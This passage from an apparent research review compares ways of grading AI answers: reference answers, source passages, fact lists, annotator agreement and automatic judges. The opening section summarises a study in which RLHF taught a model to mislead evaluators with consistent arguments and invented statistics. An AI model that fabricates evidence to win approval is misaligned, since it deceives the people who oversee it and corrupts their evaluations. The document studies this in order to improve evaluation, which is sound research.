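Post-training can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model answer two-option questions about long passages before and after RLHF. The model chose an option and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, all native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering work, had the passage and three minutes,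 but no answer key. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people far longer than three minutes to read.

The training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the wrong answers more persuasive. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With another, trained on data from a public site where users compare chatbots, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, so laziness does not explain the change.

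The evaluators' comments suggest why the arguments persuaded them. Before training, the model's arguments were often inconsistent, for example starting with a defense of one option and ending with a defense of the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, its invented evidence was more believable, and its logical errors were subtler. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded for correct answers, as determined by people who had no time limit. When that version was wrong, it misled evaluators far less often.

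*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether annotators learn to spot a bad system by seeing many of its answers. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. When participants never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

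Even that feedback did not always protect them. In the first experiment, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time on the last question, which they had been unsure about. Across all conditions, the model was no less persuasive on the final question when it argued for a falsehood than when it argued for the truth. The model was trying to persuade people in conversation, so these rates do not carry over to annotators who read a single sentence. The correct answers also came after each verdict, whereas an annotator with a reference has it beforehand. Still, the results suggest that practice without correct answers teaches people little about which answers to trust.

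Annotators can rule out few answers when they have only the question to go on. *SCAI-QReCC Shared Task on Conversational Question Answering* (2022) paid crowd workers six cents per answer, for an estimated 30 seconds of work, to judge whether it was a plausible reply to its question. The workers accepted 1,863 answers and rejected 107 as implausible and 108 as malformed. The 90% acceptance rate does not measure how many answers were correct, because a plausible answer can be false. The workers accepted more than one answer for 465 questions, including 13 for one question. Many of these were paraphrases, but others differed in content and some may have contradicted each other, in which case the workers must have accepted some false answers.

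### How Muller and colleagues made their references

Muller and colleagues needed full-sentence reference answers in Arabic, Bengali, English, Japanese and Russian. They knew of no such dataset outside English, so they built GEN-TyDiQA from an existing dataset called TyDiQA. Each TyDiQA question comes with a Wikipedia article, and many also have a gold passage and a short answer copied from it. These short answers, such as "1645" for the question of when the English Revolution ended, are too bare for grading whole sentences.

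Crowd workers wrote the references from the gold passages. They were told to write "no answer" if the passage did not settle the question, and not to answer with only "yes" or "no", which makes no sense on its own. Five other workers who saw the same passage then voted out the weaker answers. This left 2,686 references: 859 in Arabic, 595 in Russian, 593 in English, 550 in Japanese and 89 in Bengali. They cover 53% to 80% of the TyDiQA questions, depending on the language.

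To set the pay, Muller and colleagues first did 100 examples of each task themselves and estimated how long it took:

| Task | Workers per item | Pay per worker | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reference | 1 | $0.50 | 2 minutes |
| Check a reference | 5 | $0.15 | 37.5 seconds |
| Grade a system's answer | 3 | $0.10 | 24 seconds |

Muller and colleagues aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, although the rate for checking comes to $14.40. Each reference cost $1.25 in wages, and grading one answer cost $0.30. A reference costs more than a grade, but it can be reused for every system that answers the same question. By the same arithmetic, grading about 20,000 answers in 34 rounds cost about $6,000 in wages, while the surviving references cost about $3,400.

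That reuse works for a fixed test set but doesn't help with new questions. Gabburo, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Knowledge Transfer from Answer Ranking to Answer Generation* that writing an answer costs much more than labelling an existing sentence as right or wrong. Three of them had worked on GEN-TyDiQA, which they describe as too small to train a generator.

### The comparison with and without a reference

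Annotators graded answers from the English version of the system, either with or without a GEN-TyDiQA reference. The last column below was calculated for this report as a comparison, and shows the results expected if five people graded by tossing coins.

| | Without a reference | With a reference | Five coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more agreed | 55.00% | 85.36% | 37.50% |
| All agreed | 16.43% | 55.25% | 6.25% |
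| Fleiss' kappa | 0.1387 | 0.5071 | 0 |

(The running text of the paper gives the second kappa as 0.5017, probably because two digits changed places. The difference is too small to matter.)

The share of unanimous verdicts more than tripled when annotators had a reference answer. Without one, the share was closer to that from coin tosses than to that from annotators who had a reference.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators beyond what chance would give. It is needed because raw agreement can be high even when annotators ignore the answers. If five annotators voted at random, each choosing "correct" 70% of the time, their kappa would be 0, yet at least four of them would agree on 56% of the answers and all five on 17%. Those rates are almost exactly the same as the ones for annotators without a reference.

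The formula is

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same verdict. *P*ₑ is the share who would do so by chance, if the overall proportion of "correct" votes stayed the same but the votes had nothing to do with the answers. Kappa is therefore the part of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved.

Muller and colleagues do not publish *P* or *P*ₑ, or say how many annotators graded each answer in this experiment. Five is a reasonable assumption, because they used five to check references, and "four or more" could not differ from "all" with fewer than five. If so, *P* and *P*ₑ can be calculated from the published table.

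Five annotators form ten pairs. All ten agree if the vote is unanimous, six agree if it splits four to one, and four agree if it splits three to two. Without a reference, 16.43% of the votes were unanimous, 38.57% split four to one and 45.00% split three to two, so

*P* = 0.1643 × 1 + 0.3857 × 0.6 + 0.4500 × 0.4 = 0.576

The same calculation with a reference gives

*P* = 0.5525 × 1 + 0.3011 × 0.6 + 0.1464 × 0.4 = 0.792

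Putting these values and the published kappas into the formula shows that pairs of annotators agreed about 58% of the time without a reference, when chance alone would have given 50.7%. With a reference, they agreed about 79% of the time, compared with 57.7% by chance.

Chance agreement rose because the votes became more lopsided. The more common verdict took about 56% of the votes without a reference and about 70% with one. The table doesn't show which verdict that was, but if the annotators graded the same answers both times, the system's measured accuracy must have moved by about 14 percentage points, or by about 26 if the more common verdict also changed. The reference therefore did more than reduce random noise, and at least one of the two methods must have given a substantially wrong accuracy.

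A kappa of 0.51 is still modest, and the annotators split three to two on nearly 15% of the answers even with a reference. Other projects have measured higher agreement. Valjakka and colleagues had two people label the same 300 answers, allowing them to search the web when the reference did not settle a claim, and measured a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked the responses of 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.977 for every model.

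Both projects used Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two annotators, so the comparison is rough. Neither tested its annotators without references, and their questions, instructions and annotators all differed from those of Muller and colleagues. Their results show that high agreement is possible when people have references, but not how much of it the references caused.

### Agreement is not accuracy

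*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) studied crowd workers who judged public statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. It distinguishes internal agreement, among the workers, from external agreement, between the workers and the experts. Muller and colleagues measured only internal agreement in their experiment. They write that annotators always had a reference so that they could "properly" catch hallucinations that led to false answers, but they do not report how many hallucinations the annotators caught or missed.

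We can estimate accuracy from agreement if we make the strong assumption that annotators err independently and are as likely to misjudge a true answer as a false one. If each is right with probability *a*, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 57.6% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 69%, and agreement of 79.2% to about 88%.

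That would be a large gain, and some improvement is at least believable, given how badly people did in the other studies without the correct answer. But the same formula also fits annotators who are right only 31% and 12% of the time, because it counts shared mistakes the same as shared successes. It also assumes that annotators judge independently, which is least safe to assume when they are all reading the same reference.

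The claim about speed has even less evidence. In their introduction, Muller and colleagues say that references "dramatically speed-up annotations" compared with reference documents, but they publish no timings to support this. Their agreement table compares annotation with and without references, and they don't say whether annotators without references had any documents to read. The estimate of 24 seconds per answer applies only to grading with a reference. A speed-up is likely, since comparing two sentences takes less time than reading a document. The workers given ten Wikipedia passages took 2.53 minutes per claim, which also suggests a speed-up, although the claims were deliberately tricky.

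The experiment also covered only one system in one language, and the published results have no confidence intervals. English was the only language with enough of Amazon's "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for their past performance, for Muller and colleagues to restrict the work to them. Agreement may have been lower in the other four languages.

### Can a shared reference make everyone wrong?

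Suppose the reference for the Harlow Bridge question says that the bridge opened in 1931, when work on it began, rather than in 1934. Five conscientious annotators will all accept the wrong date and reject the right one. Without the reference, some of them might have looked the bridge up and voted the other way, and their disagreement would have warned the researchers that something needed checking.

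The checks on GEN-TyDiQA reduce this danger but do not remove it. The writer and the five checkers all worked from the same passage, so an error in it would probably mislead them all. Muller and colleagues print a sample reference, in Japanese, which states that 23,515 people "were killed in the river" in the Battle of Stones River, an American Civil War battle named after the river.

The choice of reference can also affect results even when the system stays the same. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scored the same outputs from two annotators against two sets of references in six languages. One annotator's score fell from 91.62 to 86.67 when the references changed, and the other's changed by 2.00 points. For the first annotator, Swedish was the only language without a clear effect. Both sets of Swedish references were biased in the same direction, so comparing two references can miss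 a bias they share.

Machine translation researchers have argued for years about whether a reference sways the people who use it, an effect called reference bias. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), one expected result is that translations similar to the reference receive inflated scores. In *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) concluded that annotators were strongly biased in this way. In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) collected new crowd judgments with stricter quality controls and found no significant evidence of bias.

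*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a study of faulty reference translations, cites Ma and colleagues (2017) as extending the 2016 finding, although the abstract of the 2017 paper states the opposite. The disagreement between the 2016 and 2017 papers concerns graded scores for translations, where many wordings are acceptable. For a question about a date, wording should matter less and an error in the reference should matter more, because the verdict can depend on one number.

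People can recognize a bad reference when they see it beside a good one. Kim and colleagues damaged reference translations, for example by swapping names or adding a negation, and showed native speakers the source text with the clean and damaged versions side by side. The speakers preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. The annotators at Amazon had a much harder job if a reference was wrong, because they saw only one version and were expected to spend 24 seconds on each answer.

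## Should answers be checked against a reference answer, the source passages, or both?

A user asked a retrieval-based system for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. The exchange is in RAGTruth, a collection of such answers in which human annotators marked the errors. They marked this answer as contradicting its source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the answer without the passages to an automatic judge, a language model that does the annotator's job. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When they added the passages, it flagged the answer because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly up to $500.

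An admission of ignorance usually looks careful, so the wording alone did not reveal the error. A reference answer containing the price range would have revealed it, as the source passages did. The two kinds of evidence agree here but often differ, because annotators use a reference to check whether an answer is true and the passages to check whether the system had grounds for it.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

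Suppose a system says of the Harlow Bridge, "It opened in 1934 and was the longest bridge in the county." With the short reference "1934", an annotator can confirm the year but not the claim about length. A full-sentence reference, such as "The Harlow Bridge opened to traffic in 1934, three years after work began," gives the annotator more facts to check against, but still nothing about the bridge's length.

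The retrieved passages would show that the system had no source for the claim. But the full document might mention the bridge's length in a paragraph that the search step did not fetch. An annotator with the full document would then approve the claim, although the generator must have guessed or relied on memory.

A list of required facts might include "opened in 1934" as essential and "work began in 1931" as a useful extra. The annotator ticks off the facts that the answer contains, which shows what it leaves out. But the list has no entry for the county record, so the annotator has nothing to compare that claim with.

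| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reference answer | An error in the main fact | Whether other claims are true, or whether the passages support the answer | Low: someone copies a few words from a passage |
| Full-sentence reference | An error in the main fact, or an incomplete explanation | Whether additions are true, or whether the passages support the answer | Moderate: $1.25 each in wages for GEN-TyDiQA |
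| Retrieved passages | Claims that the passages contradict or do not back | Errors in the passages, and facts that the search missed | Nothing to write, but someone has to read them for each answer |
| Whole source document | The same, with the context that the search left out | Errors in the document, and whether the generator saw the relevant part | Nothing to write, but slow to read |
| List of required facts | Omissions | False additions, and whether the passages support the answer | High: an hour or more of trained work per question |

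*A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) describes grading with a reference as simpler for summaries too, because grading without one requires a careful scoring scheme and people who understand the source document well.

### Checking each sentence against a source

The most thorough source checks go sentence by sentence. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, labelled about 12,000 sentences from 4,398 answers in English and Chinese, with encyclopedia articles as the source. For each sentence, the annotator finds the matching fragment of the article, picks one of four labels and corrects the sentence if necessary. One question asked about Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics:

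| What the answer said | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry | No hallucination | None |
| He wrote a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" | Contradictory | Change the title to "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" |
| He worked on the theory of numbers and helped to develop the decimal system | Unverifiable | Delete the decimal system |
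| It hoped the reply was helpful | No fact | None |

"Unverifiable" means only that the article doesn't mention the decimal system, so the claim could still be true. Even "contradictory" is debatable here, because the article says Khayyam's surviving works "include" three titles, which does not rule out a fourth. Still, a developer can use the labels to see which words are the problem and what the source has instead, which a single verdict on the whole answer would not show.

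Annotating one answer in this detail by hand typically takes 20 minutes, 50 times the 24 seconds that Muller and colleagues allowed for grading a shorter answer against a reference. At that rate, the whole dataset would have taken one person almost 1,500 hours. Ji, Gu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 draft the annotations and people check them. The drafts matched the human annotations for 87% of the labels and 79% of the corrections, but people who edit a draft may leave some of its mistakes uncorrected, so these figures probably overstate GPT-4's accuracy.

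Sentence labels also show where errors cluster. In English, a sentence had a 58.5% chance of containing a hallucination if an earlier sentence in the same answer did, and a 14.6% chance otherwise. Ji, Gu and colleagues take this as confirmation that errors snowball. But part of the gap must come from the mix of answers, because an early error is also a sign that the answer came from the weaker of two setups, each of which made up half of the design. The stronger setup used GPT-3.5 with the article in its prompt, and about 90% of its English sentences were free of hallucination. The weaker one used an early version of a smaller model, InternLM-7B, without the article, and only 41% of its English sentences were free of hallucination.

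Some questions have no single correct reference answer. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) studies a chatbot for questions such as whether abortion should be legal. The chatbot receives arguments for and against from the website ProCon, and has to restate all of them and add none. An argument it adds counts as a hallucination, and one it leaves out counts as an omission. Answers are not graded on whether the arguments are true.

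Ten outside annotators checked 274 of these answers, with five annotators per answer. Chang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Fleiss' kappa but also works when some items have more ratings than others. Alpha was 0.60 for hallucinations and 0.73 for omissions. The majority vote matched the researchers' own labels 90% of the time on hallucinations and 94% on omissions.

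Omissions are probably easier to catch than hallucinations because the annotator has a list of at most six arguments and looks for each one. To find a hallucination, the annotator has to decide whether anything in the answer goes beyond the list, which is harder when the answer changes the meaning only slightly, such as by turning "consensus" into "unanimity". Chang and colleagues class this type of change as a partial hallucination, separate from clear errors.

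An alpha of 0.60 is similar to the kappa of 0.51 that Muller and colleagues measured with references, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. People can evidently agree without a reference answer if the source is short and well organised. Judging without a reference cost more, though. The annotation company charged $49 an hour for 25 hours, or about 90 cents per judgment, compared with 10 cents for grading with a reference.

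Checking against source passages can also reject a correct answer. For *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote full-sentence reference answers from gold passages. Annotators later rated how faithful answers were to the passages on a scale from 1 to 4. The references scored 3.9 against the gold passages but only 3.0 against the top three passages from a search, because the search did not always find the text the reference was based on.

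Two systems that answered from the searched passages ranked in opposite orders on faithfulness, which measures how well the passages support an answer, and appropriateness, which measures how good the answer looks. A small model trained on this dataset scored 3.8 for faithfulness and 3.2 for appropriateness, while GPT-3.5 scored 3.0 and 3.6. The small model stuck to its passages even when they were irrelevant to the question. A developer who used only one of the scales would pick a different model depending on which one it was.

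### Fact lists and citation checks at TREC

The largest recent trials of fact lists and support judgments come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its track on retrieval-augmented generation, research teams answer the same questions using the same collection of about 113 million web passages, and NIST's assessors check a selection of the answers.

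TREC has used fact lists since 2003 and calls the facts "nuggets". *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2024 track used them. An assessor reads the relevant documents, writes up to 20 short facts and marks each as "vital" or "okay". For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, one vital fact was that they sold slaves to European traders, and one "okay" fact was that their actions did lasting harm to Africa. The main score is the share of the vital facts that the answer fully contains, so an answer that fully contains five of eight scores 0.625. Adding an invented claim to the answer would not change that score. Pradeep and colleagues state that they measure only how much of the required information an answer includes.

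Writing a list from scratch took about 2.5 hours per question. Editing a GPT-4o draft took about an hour, which suggests that the assessors did more than approve it. The team also tried using GPT-4o for every step, from judging which documents were relevant to checking answers for the listed facts. This ranked whole systems much as assessors with edited lists did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 means an identical order and 0 no relation). The average tau on individual questions was only 0.49. A fully automatic list can therefore help to compare systems but is a poor guide to which particular answer is bad. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) raises another problem with lists drafted by a language model, which is that a competent question-answering system can score well by predicting the facts on the list, exactly or approximately.

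For the support check, an assessor reads one sentence of an answer and a passage that it cites, then chooses full, partial or no support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, report almost 11,000 such judgments on 45 systems and 36 questions. Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that fully supports it, the second cites one that partly supports it, and the third cites nothing. The answer's precision is 1.5 divided by two citations, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5 divided by three sentences, or 0.5. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget only covered checking the first, so a sentence could be judged unsupported even if the second passage it cited supported it.

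Judging whether passages support an answer is hard. When assessors worked unaided, their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. The published label counts imply that chance would give about 34%, so Cohen's kappa was about 0.33. On a different set of questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%, or a kappa of about 0.57. Seeing the label may have helped them notice things, or they may have deferred to it.

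Some of the disagreement came from assessors' mistakes. Another person re-examined a sample of the disputed cases without seeing the labels. In cases from the unaided part, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One passage gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and 19, yet the assessor found no support for a sentence saying that both were 19. In other cases, assessors marked claims as fully supported although they had the passage and it did not contain those claims, probably because they relied on what they already knew.

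The 2025 track kept the two checks separate and replaced short questions with requests several sentences long. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why one check is not enough. A user asks about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. One answer sentence lists those four topics as facets of sport's social impact. It was rated as fully supported by its cited document, although it does little more than repeat the request. It would get little or no credit if checked against a list of facts. Assessors completed this work for only 22 requests, and the best of the 20 submissions they graded entirely by hand contained just 39% of the vital facts on average.

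### When a correct reference makes the judge worse

Kumar and colleagues gave automatic judges different evidence for the same answers, keeping the model and instructions the same. The TREC studies did not do this with their assessors. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items not flagged. A score of 0.5 is chance.

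They used two collections with existing correctness labels. FRANK contains summaries of news articles, each with a reference summary written by a person. HaluEval QA contains questions, each with a short text containing the relevant knowledge, one correct answer, and one hallucinated answer.

| What the judge received as evidence | News summaries (FRANK) | Single-answer questions (HaluEval QA) |
|---|---|---|
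| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| The reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

Without evidence, the judge flagged 93% of the news-summary sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it missed a few more errors. With only the reference summary, it flagged 85% of the correct sentences. With both, it flagged 70%, so adding a correct summary written by a person reversed most of the improvement from the article.

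Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compares the two summaries because this is easier than checking against the article. The summaries are similar in length and structure, whereas checking a sentence against the article requires first finding the relevant part, which may not exist. The researchers present this as an interpretation, and their experiment does not test it.

On the single-answer questions, the reference worked better than the source. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a correct answer in this collection repeats the reference, so the judge can approve it by matching the words. False alarms fell from about 15% with the source to 4% with the reference, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in balanced accuracy. The share of hallucinated answers caught, a fairer comparison, rose only from 85.0% to 88.2%.

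### One right answer or many

The two results are compatible because an answer can differ from the reference either by contradicting it or by adding information that it omits. If the reference says that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1934 and the answer says 1931, at least one of them is wrong. But if a reference summary of a news article says that two people died in a fire, and a generated summary says that the fire began in a kitchen, both can be faithful to the article. A judge that has only the reference finds no support for the claim about the kitchen and reports an error.

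Consider a judge that flags every answer that differs from the reference. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that differ from it and *c* is the share of correct answers that differ, then

balanced accuracy = (*w* + 1 − *c*) / 2

For questions with one short answer, *w* is near 1 and *c* is near 0, so the result is near 1. When many answers are acceptable, *c* also approaches 1, so the result falls towards 0.5 even if the reference is perfect. The real judges' flags follow this pattern, though less mechanically. With only the reference, the judge flagged about 95% of wrong sentences and 85% of correct ones on FRANK, compared with 88% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones on HaluEval QA.

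Many questions fall between these extremes. In GEN-TyDiQA, a question about a year has one answer, while "What do pallid sturgeons eat?" can have several. A correct answer may also differ from a full-sentence reference by leaving out or replacing its extra details.

The source also has to be the right one. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge another question's passages, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free RAGTruth answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true source. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the true source did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A bad search is therefore a problem for a grader who relies on its results, as well as for the generator.

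A more capable judge did not make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 human-labeled claims, three models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

The evidence for the reversal comes from one summary collection, FRANK, and one question collection, HaluEval QA, with one judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three runs on each collection gave almost the same numbers. The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, had predicted the FRANK results, but they recorded the predictions in a private archive that outsiders cannot yet check. They added the HaluEval QA comparison after the planned tests, as an exploratory analysis. On FRANK, a small language model classified whether the errors reported by the judge model matched the marked ones, and no person checked its output.

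### Do people react in the same way?

Kumar and colleagues did not test human graders, so extending their result to annotators is an inference. The distinction between one answer and many applies to anyone who treats a difference from the reference as an error, but people can follow an instruction not to do this. Under Valjakka and colleagues' rules, for example, an annotator would look up the kitchen fire before rejecting it.

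Some evidence from human grading suggests that the choice between a reference and the source affects the results. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people grade news summaries in four ways, including against a reference summary and against the article. The correlation between these two sets of ratings was near zero. People rated GPT-3's summaries above those of smaller, specially trained models when grading against the article, but below them when grading against the reference.

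This does not show that the article made people more accurate. Ratings made with the article correlated strongly with how much people liked a summary when they had no article, and people tended to like longer summaries. The ratings also concerned whether a summary picked out the important content, not whether it was true. Crowd workers agreed much more (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75) when the researchers split each reference into single facts and asked only whether the summary contained each one. Answers to small yes-or-no questions seem to depend less on personal taste.

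Graders may not need to read the whole source, either. Kumar and colleagues found that when the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it caught 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. In *HighRES* (2019), people judged summaries against a document in which other people had highlighted the important parts. Highlighting could make source checks more practical, but choosing the wrong sentences would hide the evidence from graders.

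### Using both

For questions with one right answer, annotators should have both a reference answer and the retrieved passages, and should give a separate verdict on each. They need the reference to catch the misprinted year of Newton's death, which the generator copied faithfully, and the passages to see that his Lincolnshire birthplace, although true, came from somewhere else. A single verdict based on both texts would not show which test an answer had failed, and in such verdicts on FRANK, the reference also outweighed the article.

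For open-ended questions, a sample answer is a poor test of truth. The passages or the full document can show which claims lack support, and a fact list can show what the answer is missing. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) combines the two checks in one score. Its automatic evaluator credits a listed fact only if the answer includes it and cites a document that contains it. The score doesn't penalise false additions, so every sentence in the answer still needs a separate check.

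Another option is to derive the reference from the source before looking at the answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested this on a related task, checking the values that an AI system passes to software tools. A program worked out the expected value from the full history of the exchange before the judge saw the system's value. This improved all six automatic judges across three test collections. For question answering, an annotator could write down what the passages say before reading the generated answer, which should make a fluent error less persuasive. Like other single references, one derived this way can lead a judge to reject a different value that is also correct.

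## Which false answers does a reference miss, and which correct ones does it reject?

A grader who checks answers against a reference may reject a correct answer (a false alarm) or accept a wrong one (a miss). Recent data suggest that false alarms are much more common. But misses are more serious when the reference is meant to catch hallucinations, because people rarely recheck an answer that has passed.

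### Correct answers that fail

Some correct answers are rejected only because their wording differs from the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) graded answers to the question of which sports team is nicknamed the "Black Caps". The references included "New Zealand national cricket team" and "NZ cricket team". One system answered "New Zealand Cricket", and an automatic judge that had only the references marked it wrong. People who looked the fact up accepted it. The rejection had some basis, since New Zealand Cricket is also the name of the sport's governing body, but the user would have learned the right team.

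Programs that compare text directly do much worse. Exact match accepts an answer only if its wording is the same as a reference, apart from details such as capital letters. Feng and colleagues tried it on 141 answers that people had judged correct or incorrect. It rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser program, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, rejected only 19 of the correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Other ways of reducing false rejections also let wrong answers through.

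A correct answer can also differ from the reference in substance. One system answered "Melbourne" to a question about where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The references gave Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the judge scored the answer 0. Another question was about where a river begins and ends, but the reference gave only the end.

Careful question writing can prevent some of this. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company", and they had to choose facts that would not change. Users of a voice assistant follow no such rules, so a test set built from natural questions will contain more questions with several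 correct answers or answers that change.

A reference that gives an exact number can lead a grader to reject a close answer, even when the question is clear. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the benchmark made at Google, includes a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 54 missions and agencies in 2019. The reference is 8,282, and a model's answer of 8,333 was wrong under the automatic grader's original instructions. The revision adds a range to such references, here 8,199 to 8,365. It still requires an exact match for small counts, but allows about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones.

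The ranges can also let false answers through. Another question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference is 2,111,578. One model's answer was off by only 46, and rejecting it would be harsh. But the new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer that is off by 100,000 would also pass.

### Answers that have gone out of date

A reference can be correct when written and wrong a few years later. Feng and colleagues found a list that gave Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so the judge rejected a system's answer of Columbus, which is now correct. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023 that still lists China instead of India as the most populous country.

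Jiang and colleagues took the time-sensitive questions (those whose answers can change over time) from five popular benchmarks. A program then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the answers as of July 2025. The share of time-sensitive questions on which the reference disagreed with the search ranged from 24% in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, to 64% in BoolQ.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference was out of date. Across eight models, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B had some of the highest rates. They suggest that newer models are affected more because their knowledge is more recent. But the program that produced the "current" answers also used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, so part of the effect may come from checking these models against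 answers they helped produce.

Some references are certainly outdated, but the drift figures probably also overstate how many. When people checked 105 of the search results, about 10% did not accurately reflect the evidence found, and such an error can make a good reference look outdated. BoolQ questions have yes-or-no answers, and two answers chosen at random would disagree only about half the time, so ageing alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 64%.

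An old reference can also make a grader miss a false answer from a retrieval-based system. If a passage and a reference share an outdated fact, the generator copies it and the grader approves it. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of these passages are as old as the references. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the references when it answered without the passage, but it agreed with the references 12.2 points more often when it had the passage.

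GEN-TyDiQA has a small mismatch between the dates of its references and the text its system searched. The references come from passages in a dataset published in 2020, but Muller and colleagues had their system search copies of Wikipedia from May 2021. An answer based on a newer article could therefore contradict the reference and still be right.

### False details beside a correct answer

A short reference covers the main fact, but a model often adds others. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) includes a question asking whether UNESCO currently lists Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance, as "inscribed" or "proclaimed". The correct answer is "inscribed", its status since November 2009. A model chose the right word but dated the status to December 2011. A grader whose reference is the single word "inscribed" would accept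 the whole answer, including the wrong date.

Sometimes a grader can't tell from the reference whether an answer contains an error. A SimpleQA question asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949, and the reference is Sri Prakasa. One model named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950. Either the question or the answer has the wrong year, and the reference gives only a name, so it can't settle which.

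Haas and colleagues found that the automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts on long answers, so they told it to judge only the part that answers the question and ignore the rest, unless the rest contradicts the reference. Their instructions include an example answer that correctly names Barack Obama's daughters and adds their correct birth dates. The grader would accept wrong dates too, because the rule makes its verdicts more consistent by leaving such additions unchecked.

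Human annotators receive similar instructions. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had annotators grade answers from four language models by hand against references. Under their guidelines, once a response contains the correct answer, annotators "do not have to verify" its other claims, unless a claim is so irrational that it spoils the whole response. An invented date or place is usually not irrational, so it passes.

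Such a rule changes whether annotators accept the earlier example, "Paris, founded in 1887", as an answer to a question about the capital of France. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators had to reject it because they checked every claim, while Ilia and Aziz's would accept it. The reference is "Paris" in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the instructions.

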